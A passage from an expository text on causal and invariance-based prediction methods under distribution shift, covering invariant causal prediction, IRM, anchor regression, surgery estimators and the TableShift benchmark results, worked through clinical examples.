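| Who chooses the meals | Cov(X₁, U) | Error of 1.5X₁ | Error of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, as in training | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A hospital, at random | 0 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Nurses, who give stressed patients less sugar | −0.5 | 1.75 | 1 |

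P(Y | X₁) is different in each row, although blood sugar responds to meals and stress in the same way in all of them. The nurses could cause this problem even if the training data had no hidden confounding. If they choose meals based on stress that they judge by eye and nobody records, the meals depend on part of U, and step 4 of the proof fails.

The causal function has the same average error in every row. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) describes this for linear models with additive interventions. With hidden confounding, the distribution of the target given its direct causes may change, but the causal function's average error stays the same as long as nobody intervenes on the target. Christiansen and colleagues therefore state their worst-case theorem for the causal function rather than the best fit to the training data. The causal function has the smallest worst-case error if the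 possible environments include one in which a hospital assigns meals at random.

Some shifts leave the confounding unchanged. If every patient eats an extra snack with c units of sugar, stressed patients still eat more than others. The error of 1.5X₁ becomes 0.75 + 0.25c², which is below 1 when c is less than 1. The best prediction is then X₁ + 0.5(X₁ − c), whose error is 0.75 for a snack of any size. It combines the effect of the meal with what the meal indicates about the patient's stress. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, build a method on this sum. The clinic could work out c from the average of the new meals, without new blood tests. But the method assumes that the inputs and the noise are related as they were in training. If a hospital assigned the meals at random, adding the second term would raise the error from 1 to 1.25.

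### When the target's mechanism changes

Bühlmann states the worst-case result for environments that do not act directly on the target and do not change how it responds to the inputs. The drug in the blood-sugar example breaks this condition. A weaker drug that only halved the effect of meals would break it too, but would raise the errors less. The causal predictor's error would rise from 1 to 1.25, and the two-input model's from 0.2 to 0.21.

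Peters and colleagues say that researchers can often verify that nobody intervened on the target. That claim is reasonable for their gene-deletion experiments, where the experimenters know which gene they removed. It is harder to justify for a new hospital or a later year, because nobody designed the shift.

The inputs alone may not show what has changed either. In the training data, sugary meals go with high sensor readings. This correlation disappears if a fault mixes up the readings or if a drug blocks the effect of the meal. After the fault, the clinic should ignore the sensor and use X₁. After the drug, it should ignore the meal and use 0.8X₂, which has an error of 0.2. The variance of the readings would differ in this example (2.25 after the fault and 1.25 after the drug), but a fault that also reduced the variance to 1.25 would produce the same unlabelled data as the drug. Some laboratory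 measurements of blood sugar would distinguish the two cases, because after the fault they would no longer agree with the sensor.

### When inputs leave the familiar range

Suppose blood sugar rises with the meal only until the meal is 3 units above average, and then levels off. If meal size X₁ follows a normal distribution, only about one training meal in 740 exceeds that level, so a straight line fits the data almost perfectly. At a festival where everybody eats 6 units more than average, the causal predictor predicts a rise of 6, but the actual rise averages 3. The causal predictor's error is 10 and the two-input model's is 0.56. Both errors are the same as for the patients confined to bed, because blood sugar is again 3 units away from the value predicted from the meal.

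The target's mechanism, P(Y | X₁), is the same at the festival as before, but the clinic never learned it for such large meals. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the true relation could be any continuous function, no model has a guarantee outside the range of the training data, even if the relation inside that range is known perfectly.

Some knowledge of the relation's shape restores part of the guarantee. If the clinic knew that the relation was a straight line everywhere, it could extrapolate to any distance. If it knew only that the slope stays between −K and K, two candidate functions that agree at the edge of the training range could differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ beyond it. Without hidden confounding, the error from extrapolating is at most 4K²δ² above the best possible. With K = 1 and meals 3 units beyond the training range, this bound is 36, compared with an actual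 excess of 9 at the festival. The bound grows with the square of the distance, so it is useful only for inputs close to the training data.

### The price of protection

A causal predictor protects against strong shifts in the other inputs but is less accurate when shifts are mild. In the blood-sugar example, the clinic accepts an error of 1 instead of 0.2 while nothing changes, but avoids an error of 3.08 if the readings get mixed up. If a mix-up is the only danger, the causal predictor lowers the average error only when mix-ups affect more than about 28% of future cases. It does not protect against changes in how meals affect blood sugar, and a clinic that relied on X₁ would be worse off if they occurred.

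A clinic with some idea of how noisy its sensors might get can do better than either model. If it is confident that their noise variance will not exceed 1.5, the model with the smallest worst-case error is the one that is best at 1.5, which is 0.6X₁ + 0.4X₂.

| Model | Error at noise variance 0.25 | At 1.5 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ | 0.2 | 1 | 6.44 |
| 0.6X₁ + 0.4X₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.96 |
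| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As long as sensor noise stays within the limit the clinic planned for, the compromise's error is at most 0.6, while the causal predictor's error is always 1. The best weight on the sensor shrinks as the clinic allows for more noise, and it reaches zero only when the clinic sets no limit.

The compromise depends on getting the limit right. Its error passes 1 when the noise variance exceeds 4, and at 10 it is almost twice that of the causal predictor. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a model that minimizes worst-case error over a planned set of shifts has a worst case no larger than the causal function's if the actual shifts fall within that set. If they fall outside it, the model may do worse than the causal function.

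If a model's worst-case error is no larger than the causal function's, the average squared difference between their predictions is at most 4 Var(U) in every environment. In the unconfounded example, both models would typically be within 1 unit of the true blood sugar, so their predictions would typically differ by at most 2 units. When the target is noisy, this bound is loose enough to allow a model that is more accurate than the causal one.

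Anchor regression, covered in the next section, finds compromises of this kind for linear models. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method, which needs data from two environments and has a setting γ. At γ = 0 it is ordinary least squares on the combined data. As γ grows, it gives more weight to keeping the error stable in the directions in which the environments differ. With equal amounts of data from sensors with noise variances of 0.25 and 1.5, setting γ to 1 gives exactly 0.6X₁ + 0.4X₂, and very large values give the causal predictor X₁.

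The stable solution need not be causal. Berarducci and colleagues prove their worst-case result without assuming a causal graph, and they need further conditions to give the solution a causal meaning. Suppose the two training environments are the clinic before and after the drug that blocks the effect of meals. For large γ, the method selects X₂, the raw sensor reading, because only the sensor works the same way in both. The raw reading is off by W, which gives an error of 0.25 in each environment. Its error would also stay at 0.25 for the patients confined to bed and at the festival, where the causal predictor's error was 10. It would fail if the sensor wore out or the readings got mixed up. A clinic that trusts its sensors but expects new drugs and new kinds of patients should predict from the effect and leave out the cause.

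## Methods for finding the relations that stay stable

In the blood-sugar example, the best choice between the meal and the sensor depended on which mechanism was about to change. A clinic that knows its causal graph and can foresee the change will choose well. Researchers have developed methods for modellers who know less. Some of these methods start from a causal graph and a list of mechanisms that might change. Others need only data from several environments, or a limit on the size of the shifts.

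### Selection diagrams

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced selection diagrams in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011). A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra square nodes, each with an arrow to a variable whose mechanism may differ between environments. The square nodes play the same role as the node E in earlier sections, but the modeller places them in advance. The modeller assumes that any variable without a square node has the same mechanism in every environment, and has to defend this strong assumption.

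Transportability theory uses the diagram to work out whether a result from one environment holds in another, and how to adjust it if it does not. For example, suppose a randomised trial on the ward measures how well the drug works in severe and in mild cases, and a second hospital differs only in severity. The diagram then has one square node, pointing at S. Writing P* for probabilities in the second hospital, the adjustment is

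P*(R | do(D)) = Σ P(R | s, do(D)) P*(s)

The same reweighting explains the earlier rise in the drug's average benefit from 12 points to 16. The second hospital needs only a count of its severe cases, not its own trial.

Modellers often have no data from the places where people will use their model. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) therefore look for relations that carry over without adjustment.

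### Pneumonia and intensive care

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) applies this approach to a well-known failure. Researchers had trained a model on hospital patients to predict who would die of pneumonia, hoping to use it to decide whom to admit. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care.

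Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of death depends on asthma and on care as follows:

| | Ordinary ward | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 6% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% |

Asthma raises the risk in both columns. But if the hospital sends 90% of patients with asthma to intensive care and 10% of the others, 7.4% of patients with asthma die, compared with 9.4% of the rest. If another hospital sent only 20% of its patients with asthma to intensive care, 17.2% of them would die. A model trained at the first hospital with asthma as its only input would still predict 7.4% for them.

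The graph has the arrows asthma → intensive care, asthma → death and intensive care → death, and a square node points at intensive care because admission policies differ between hospitals. With asthma as the only input, the path from the square node through intensive care to death is open. Adding intensive care as an input closes it, so the four risks in the table are the same in every hospital. When a doctor decides on admission, the patient is not yet in intensive care, but the model can give the risk both with and without it.

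This works only if the records show who received intensive care. It also fails if doctors chose patients for intensive care based on an unrecorded sign of severity, because using intensive care as an input would then open a path from the square node through severity to death.

### The surgery estimator

Choosing the right inputs is enough in the pneumonia example, but sometimes no useful set of inputs is stable. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which nobody recorded, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are at risk of heart disease. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin, so the square node points to it.

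Using aspirin as an input opens the path from the square node through aspirin and smoking to cancer. Using chest pain opens the same path, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin. A method that selects stable inputs therefore has to discard both and give every patient the average risk.

The surgery estimator keeps them by predicting for a hypothetical hospital in which smoking has no influence on who takes aspirin. In the graph, this means cutting every arrow into aspirin, including the one from the square node. With A for aspirin, C for chest pain and Y for cancer, the estimator is

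P(Y | C, do(A)) ∝ P(Y) P(C | Y, A)

The first factor on the right is the overall cancer rate, and the second describes how cancer and aspirin affect pain. Neither depends on prescribing habits, so we can estimate both from any hospital's records.

Suppose half the patients smoke, and 16% of smokers and 4% of nonsmokers have cancer, so 10% of all patients have it. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without it have chest pain. With aspirin, the figures are 60% and 5%. The table shows the true probability of cancer for a patient with chest pain under three prescribing policies.

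| Who gets aspirin | Patient on aspirin | Patient not on aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of smokers, 20% of others | 65% | 21% |
| 50% of everyone | 57% | 31% |
| 20% of smokers, 80% of others | 45% | 39% |

The surgery estimator predicts risks of 57% and 31% at all three hospitals. These predictions are wrong by about 8 to 12 points at the first and third hospitals, so a stable prediction is not necessarily correct at every hospital. A conventional model trained at the first hospital and used at the third would be wrong by 17 to 20 points. Predicting the average risk of 10% for everybody would be even less accurate for these patients.

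If the cancer rate itself varies between hospitals, no set of inputs is stable, because the target's mechanism has changed. The surgery estimator then drops P(Y) and uses only P(C | Y, A). This is stable, but it amounts to assuming that half of all patients have cancer. For a patient with chest pain who takes aspirin, it gives a 92% probability of cancer. A hospital would need to adjust this figure for its own cancer rate before telling the patient the result.

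In general, the modeller lists the variables with unstable mechanisms and pretends to intervene on them. An algorithm tries every subset of the remaining inputs and checks whether the training data are enough to compute the resulting prediction. It chooses the computable prediction that is most accurate on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the result is always stable, and that if the search fails, no stable surgery estimator exists. Every stable prediction from a subset of inputs is also a surgery estimator, so the method succeeds wherever input selection does.

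These proofs take the diagram as given, and they do not guarantee that the estimator is the most accurate choice under mild shifts. In simulations of the lung-cancer graph, ordinary least squares did better as long as prescribing stayed close to the policies in the training data.

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* ranks methods for finding stable relations by how precisely they remove unstable arrows from the graph. Selecting inputs often blocks stable paths along with unstable ones. An intervention removes all the arrows into a variable, whereas a counterfactual, such as the laboratory value a patient would have had without treatment, can remove a single arrow. The more precise methods need stronger assumptions, and computing a counterfactual requires knowing the form of the equations that relate the variables.

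### When experts cannot draw the whole graph

Experts can rarely draw a complete graph for a system with many variables. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, learn part of it from data instead. They pool the datasets, add a variable that records the environment, and test which variables are independent given others. This produces a partial graph that leaves an arrow's direction open where the data do not determine it. The modeller marks the mechanisms that may change, and the algorithm searches for predictions that would be stable in every graph consistent with the partial one. The method assumes that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph, so two effects that happen to cancel out could make its results wrong.

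Subbaswamy and Saria keep a graph in the method because agreement between datasets does not show which future shifts a model can handle. Their example is a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. If the training hospitals have different equipment but position patients the same way, a relation can hold in all of them and still fail at a hospital that positions patients differently. Methods that only compare environments have this weakness.

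### Invariant causal prediction

If the target's mechanism does not change, the target's distribution given all its direct causes is the same in every environment. Peters and colleagues use this invariance to infer which variables are the direct causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, requires data from at least two environments and a list of candidate inputs, but it does not require knowledge of which variables changed between environments.

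1. For each subset of the inputs, including the empty one, fit a regression of the target on that subset.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment. Reject the subset if they are not.
3. Report the inputs that belong to every subset that survives.

The blood-sugar example has two inputs, the meal X₁ and the sensor reading X₂, and so four subsets. Suppose the clinic has data from its usual patients, from a period when meals varied more (variance 4 instead of 1), and from a period when a worn sensor had a noise variance of 1.5 instead of 0.25. With unlimited data, the regressions would be:

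| Inputs | Usual data | More varied meals | Worn sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error 2 | 0, error 5 | 0, error 2 |
| Meal | X₁, error 1 | X₁, error 1 | X₁, error 1 |
| Sensor | 0.89X₂, error 0.22 | 0.95X₂, error 0.24 | 0.57X₂, error 0.86 |
| Both | 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂, error 0.2 | 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂, error 0.2 | 0.6X₁ + 0.4X₂, error 0.6 |

Only the meal gives the same regression in all three datasets, so the method reports the meal. With only the first two datasets, the subset with both inputs also survives, but the method still reports the meal because it is in both surviving subsets. With only the first and third datasets, the empty subset survives too, so no input is in every surviving subset and the method reports nothing. Sensor wear changes neither the meals nor blood sugar, so it provides no evidence that one affects the other.

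With probability at least 1 − α, every input the method reports is a direct cause, where α is the error rate of each test. The test wrongly rejects the true set of direct causes with probability at most α. Otherwise that set survives, so the inputs common to all surviving subsets must lie within it. The guarantee depends only on the test of the true set, so the method needs no correction for multiple testing, even though ten inputs have 1,024 subsets. Peters and colleagues also combine the confidence intervals for the coefficients from all surviving subsets, and the combined intervals contain the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

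The method protects against false claims about causes, but it can miss real ones. With data from a single environment, it never identifies any causes, and adding environments can only enlarge the set of identifiable causes. Modellers may create environments by splitting one dataset, for example by date, but not by a variable that the target affects. The number of subsets of inputs doubles with each added input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion subsets.

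The method relies on the same assumptions as the causal predictor's guarantee. If a drug blocked the effect of meals in one environment, the regression on each of the four subsets in the example would differ across environments. The method would then reject all four, so the clinic would at least know that something is wrong.

A model that uses only some of the direct causes can also fail when the others change. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) therefore choose the surviving subset that predicts best. With the first two datasets, this method would select the model with both inputs, which has an error of 0.2. That model would no longer be optimal once the sensor began to wear out, a change that neither dataset contains.

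### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction chooses from a list of variables, but the pixels of an image are not the variables of a causal graph. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed *Invariant Risk Minimization*, usually shortened to IRM, for such data. A neural network φ turns the input into features, and a simple classifier w predicts the target from them. IRM chooses both to

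minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ φ)

subject to: w is the best classifier for the features φ in every training environment e

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. For the usual loss functions, the best classifier reports the average of the target given the features. The condition therefore requires this average to be the same in every training environment.

Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They fix w at 1 and measure how much the loss in each environment would fall if w changed slightly:

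minimise Σ [Rₑ(φ) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w · φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero in every environment if rescaling the network's output would not improve the predictions in any of them. The setting λ determines how much training accuracy to trade for slopes closer to zero.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. Each digit is then coloured red or green to match the resulting label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. The causal graph is shape → label → colour, and only the mechanism from label to colour changes between environments.

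A digit's shape alone can predict the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test environment. A model trained the standard way, by minimising the average training loss, was right 17.1% of the time in the test environment, while a model trained with IRM was right 66.9% of the time. A model given the digits in grey was right 73.0% of the time.

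The penalty matters here because the two training environments differ slightly. A colour-based model that is 85% confident is slightly overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. Its average loss is 0.42, compared with 0.56 for a shape-based model, and its squared slope is 0.0075 in each environment. IRM therefore selects shape over colour only if λ is above about 19. If colour had matched the label equally often in both training environments, no value of λ would have led IRM to select shape.

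Later results were weaker. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) reran Colored MNIST with a wide search over settings and used data from the test environment to choose among them. IRM scored 50.0%, the same as random guessing, though still higher than the 30.9% from standard training.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the objective itself has flaws. To illustrate the first flaw, suppose two features of an X-ray depend on hospital routine. At hospital A, the first feature averages 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, and the second averages 2 and −2. At hospital B, the two features swap averages. Each feature also has independent noise with variance 1.

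The sum of the two features relates to the disease in the same way at both hospitals, although neither feature does on its own. The sum averages 3 in sick patients and −3 in healthy ones at both, and it classifies 98% of patients correctly. IRM selects the sum over a truly stable feature that is right 75% of the time. At a hospital where routine is unrelated to illness, the sum does not help predict the disease. Training on a third hospital where the sum had different averages would have shown that its relation to the disease is not stable.

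Rosenfeld and colleagues analyze IRM with linear features in a model with normally distributed data. They prove that if there are no more training environments than unstable features, and the averages of those features differ enough between environments, IRM always has a solution that uses unstable features and has a lower loss than the best stable model. With more environments than unstable features, IRM finds the best stable model under mild conditions. An image may have thousands of unstable features, and few projects have that many environments.

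For nonlinear features, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a model that uses stable features on almost all the training data and unstable ones everywhere else. The model's IRM penalty is close to zero because it uses unstable features on so few training examples. In a sufficiently different environment, most examples fall where the model uses unstable features, so it performs like a model from standard training. The proof doesn't show that IRM will find this solution in practice, but it does show that a model with a tiny penalty can still rely on unstable features in a new environment.

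### Shifts of limited size

The previous section described a compromise, 0.6X₁ + 0.4X₂, for a clinic that expects its sensor to wear out only to a certain degree. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021) developed in a paper of that name, finds such compromises from data. It needs an anchor, a recorded variable A that has no causes in the graph and that shifts some of the other variables. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, give the objective in a form equivalent to this:

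minimise E[(part of the error that A does not explain)²] + γ E[(part of the error that A explains)²]

The error is the target minus a linear prediction, and the explained part is what a linear regression of that error on the anchor A would predict. At γ = 1, the two parts of the loss add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. Larger values of γ penalize errors that vary with the anchor more heavily.

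Suppose the room temperature makes the sensor read too high or too low, so that X₂ := Y + W + A, where A has mean 0 and variance 0.25. The clinic recorded the temperature during training but will not have it later. If a model puts weight b on the sensor and 1 − b on the meal, its error is (1 − b)U − bW − bA, and the anchor explains the last term. Setting b to 1/(1.25 + 0.25γ) minimises the objective.

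| γ | Model | Largest average squared offset guarded against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33X₁ + 0.67X₂ | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.6X₁ + 0.4X₂ | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | X₁ | No limit |

The last column shows how to interpret γ. The model at γ = 5 has the smallest worst-case error of any linear model when the sensor's average squared offset is at most five times its training value. This allows a typical offset to be √5, or about 2.2, times as large as in training.

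The guarantee covers only the kinds of shift that the anchor produced in training. If temperature had affected people's diets rather than the sensor, the anchor would explain none of the error for any model of this form, so the solution would be 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ at every γ and would not protect against a faulty sensor. The theory also assumes that the equations are linear and that shifts add to the variables without depending on their noise.

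Anchor regression reacts to changes in averages. If the environment is the anchor, a sensor that becomes noisier but remains right on average leaves no trace in the part of the error that the anchor explains. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) extends the idea to such changes with a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients, or DRIG. It treats one environment as a reference with error R₀, gives each environment a weight ωₑ, and minimises

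R₀ + γ Σ ωₑ (Rₑ − R₀)

At γ = 0, this is the error in the reference environment, and at γ = 1, it is the weighted average error over all environments. Larger values protect against stronger shifts of the kind seen between the environments in the data. Suppose the reference sensor has a noise variance of 0.25, a worn one has 1.5, and both environments have a weight of one half. DRIG then minimizes the error for a noise variance of 0.25 + 0.625γ, so γ = 2 gives the predictor 0.6X₁ + 0.4X₂.

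DRIG's linear theory requires the reference environment to have the least variation in every direction. This requirement is natural if the reference is an undisturbed system and the other environments are experiments on it, but it may not hold for two ordinary clinics.

### Dropping the reference environment

Suppose meals vary more at clinic A (variance 4 instead of 1), while clinic B has the worn sensor. If a model puts the weights b₁ on the meal and b₂ on the sensor, the difference between its errors at the two clinics is

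R_A − R_B = 3(1 − b₁ − b₂)² − 1.25b₂²

The first term is never negative and the second is never positive, so neither clinic can serve as the reference. If DRIG were used anyway, with equal weights on the clinics, its objective would have no minimum once γ exceeded 4 with B as the reference, or 2.7 with A. Large enough weights in the predictor would make the objective arbitrarily low.

Berarducci and colleagues solve this problem in their version of causal regularization. They look for the weights at which a small change would affect the errors in both environments equally. In the example, these are b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, the causal predictor. They then add a positive penalty for any departure from these weights, whichever environment it favours. The parameter γ controls the penalty's strength.

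This approach does not need an anchor or an undisturbed environment, and the data need not come from linear equations, although the predictions are still linear. The inputs and the target need only have finite variances. But the guarantee covers only new environments whose variances and correlations stay within limits set by the two training environments.

As in the previous section, the stable weights need not be causal. In one of their simulations, the second environment shifted the target directly. The causal weights were 1 and 0, but the most stable ones were 0.44 and −0.92. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the two agree under further conditions:

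- The average of the target given its direct causes is linear and the same in every environment.
- The average product of each input and the causal predictor's error is also the same.
- The two environments differ enough in every combination of inputs.

The first condition is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction, which requires the target's whole distribution given its direct causes to stay the same.

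They use cross-validation to choose the γ with the smallest stability penalty on held-out data. This measures how reliably the method can estimate the stable weights from the two environments, but not how large the shifts at a third clinic will be, which a modeller still has to judge.

### Environments made from a single dataset

Yang and colleagues' method does not require several environments. They assume that the target equals a function of its direct causes plus noise, and that the noise is independent of the function's value. The causal predictor then has the same average squared error at every predicted value, while that of many other models varies with the prediction.

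Suppose blood sugar is always 1 unit above or below what the meal predicts, and the sensor always reads 1 unit too high or too low, with each direction equally common in both cases. The causal predictor is then always off by exactly 1. The least-squares model averages the meal and the sensor reading, so it is exactly right when the two deviations have the same sign and off by 1 when they don't. If every meal contains either 0 or 10 units of sugar, the model predicts −1, 0, 1, 9, 10 or 11. It is wrong when it predicts 0 or 10 and right otherwise.

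An analyst could expose this by giving more weight to patients with a prediction of 0 or 10. The least-squares model's average error would rise, while the causal predictor's would stay at 1. Each reweighting of the dataset acts as a synthetic environment. To cover every reweighting, Yang and colleagues only need to check the error among patients with predictions below each possible threshold. They combine these checks into a penalty, multiply it by λ, and add it to the ordinary squared error.

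In a linear simulation, the target had one direct cause and one effect among the inputs. Least squares had an error of 2.86 on data like the training data, and between 8.93 and 13.86 after the effect's mechanism changed. With a very large λ, the new method had an error of about 4.0 in every case, the same as the true causal function. In a nonlinear simulation with a neural network, the method only partly recovered the causal function. Its error after the strongest change fell from 5.01 to 2.30 at best, compared with about 1 for the causal function. The largest λ did worse than a smaller one.

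The linear simulation used noise with two peaks because the method changes nothing when the inputs and the target jointly follow a normal distribution. In that case, the least-squares model has the same error at every prediction, so the penalty is zero. In the original blood-sugar example with normal noise, the method would return the least-squares model, 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂. The method would also mislead if blood sugar were less predictable after large meals, because the causal predictor's error would then vary with its prediction.

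Even when the assumption about the noise holds, models other than the causal one may pass the check. To rule them out, Yang and colleagues assume that every model that passes makes predictions uncorrelated with the noise. Nobody can test this assumption on one dataset. Without it, the model is protected only against changes in how common different predictions are. If several environments are available, they apply the penalty within each and combine it with DRIG, which also covers changes to the equations.

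### Why no single constraint fits every shift

Many methods for images and text force the learned features to satisfy an independence condition. Some make the features independent of an attribute that should not matter, such as colour, while others require this independence only among examples with the same label. Kaur and colleagues prove that no fixed condition of this kind, including these two, suits every shift.

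Their argument starts from the features that cause the label, such as the shape of a digit. A condition that these features violate would force a model to discard useful information. Which conditions they satisfy depends on how the attribute came to be related to the label:

| Relation between label and attribute | Causal features independent of the attribute? | Independent among examples with the same label? |
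|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The label affects the attribute | No | Yes |
| A hidden variable affects both | Yes | No |
| Both affect which examples enter the data | No | Yes |

No single rule for these features fits both the second and third rows. In the second row, the graph is shape → label → colour, and only conditioning on the label blocks the path from shape to colour. In Colored MNIST, when colour matches the label 90% of the time, it matches the digit's shape 70% of the time. Making the features independent of colour would therefore remove information about shape.

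In the third row, conditioning on the label opens a path instead. Suppose smoking and air pollution both cause a disease, and hospitals in polluted regions use a newer scanner. Half the population lives in polluted regions, and half the people in every region smoke. The disease affects 10% of non-smokers in clean regions, 50% of smokers in polluted ones, and 30% of everyone else. Smoking is unrelated to the scanner in the whole population, but among the sick, 75% of non-smokers come from polluted regions, compared with 62.5% of smokers. A model whose features had to be independent of the scanner among patients with the same diagnosis would lose information about smoking.

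A third possible condition is that the label is independent of the attribute given the features. This fails in both rows because the label and the attribute are related in a way that does not go through the causal features.

Kaur and colleagues include IRM among the methods with a fixed condition, but it seems different when it compares environments rather than attributes. If the label depends on the causal features in the same way in every environment, those features satisfy IRM's condition whatever the attribute's role. IRM's difficulty, as Rosenfeld and colleagues identified, is that unstable features can satisfy the condition too.

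The choice of condition had a large effect on accuracy in experiments on photographs of toys, where the lighting depended on the kind of toy. The training environments also contained different toys, so the right condition was independence from lighting among examples with the same label and environment. This condition gave 85.4% accuracy. Leaving out the environment reduced accuracy to 79.7%, leaving out the label to 76.2%, and leaving out both to 72.7%.

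Kaur and colleagues therefore propose a method that asks the user how each attribute is related to the label and then applies the matching condition. It reached 70.4% accuracy on Colored MNIST. When they swapped the roles of two attributes in the toy photographs, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%. The type of relation can be inferred from data in simple cases, but in general the user has to supply it. The method also cannot remove the influence of an attribute that nobody recorded.

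## How causal predictors have fared on real data

The blood-sugar examples in the last two sections had a known causal graph and a known change, but real data seldom come with either. Nastl and Hardt tested causal predictors under these conditions by training about 42,000 models on 16 tasks, such as predicting who has diabetes, who receives food stamps and who votes. On every task, models that used all available inputs did at least as well in a new environment as models restricted to causes.

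### Sorting the inputs of 16 tasks

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, the benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt presented in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). The data for each task divide naturally into environments. The division is by race in the diabetes task, by region in the food-stamp task, and by school in ASSISTments, a task about pupils answering questions.

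Nobody knows the true causal graph behind such data, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs by hand, drawing on published research, government sources and a medical practitioner's advice. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider "arguably causal" set adds inputs that probably affect the target but may also be affected by it, and inputs that plausibly affect the target. Anticausal inputs are almost certainly effects of the target.

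In the diabetes task, the features counted as causal were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also leads people to change their habits and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were anticausal.

The strict rule left only 4 of 25 inputs for predicting diabetes, 4 of 23 for income, and 5 of 7,491 for death in hospital after admission to intensive care. The arguably causal sets had 17, 15 and 1,445 inputs.

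| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All inputs gave the best accuracy in both training and new environments, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal inputs did at least as well as causal ones in both, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Causal inputs did little more than predict the majority class | 7 of 16 |
| Models with all inputs lost significantly less accuracy in the new environment than models with causal inputs | 7 of 16 |
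| Models with all inputs and with arguably causal inputs lost about the same | 15 of 16 |
| Adding anticausal inputs improved accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |

"Up to error bars" means that the first two rows include ties. The anticausal result surprised Nastl and Hardt, because models with only anticausal inputs had done no better than a constant prediction in the training environment, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

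This may be partly because accuracy changes only when a classifier's predictions change. Suppose 10% of people have diabetes, so the odds are 1:9, and that obesity and high blood pressure each multiply the odds by four. Either one alone raises the probability to 31%, so a classifier that uses only one of them predicts "no diabetes" for everybody and is exactly as accurate as a classifier that uses no features. For someone with both, the odds are 16:9 and the probability is 64%, so a classifier that uses both predicts diabetes.

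Accuracy counts only the final classifications, so a causal predictor could have correct probabilities, as it should in theory, and still score no better than a constant guess. Nastl and Hardt's findings held when they switched to balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, but this measure also counts only the final classifications.

A later paper repeats part of the comparison. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, trained five kinds of model on eight TableShift datasets with Nastl and Hardt's three sets of inputs. Their average accuracies in the new environments were:

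| Model | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training environment, and risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in error between environments. The strict causal set did worst with every model. The arguably causal set did slightly better than all inputs with three of the five models, which weakens the claim that using all inputs is always best. These figures are averages over random settings, so tuning could change such small differences.

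With boosted trees, the wider causal set scored 6.8 points higher than the strict one, and adding all the remaining inputs gained only another 0.3. Most of the strict predictor's shortfall therefore came from leaving out inputs that may well be causes, which Nastl and Hardt had excluded because they could not rule out that the target affects them.

### Causal methods on the same data

Methods that look for invariant relations need at least two training environments, which were available for eight of the tasks. Nastl and Hardt tried five such methods on these tasks, including IRM and REx. None of the methods did better on any task than standard models trained with the arguably causal inputs.

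Algorithms that search for the direct causes mostly returned nothing. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one cause in only 1 of the 6 tasks it was applied to, and the PC algorithm, which builds a graph from tests of independence, did so in 4 of 14. For unemployment, PC returned a person's occupation and the number of weeks worked in the past year, though the second is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause.

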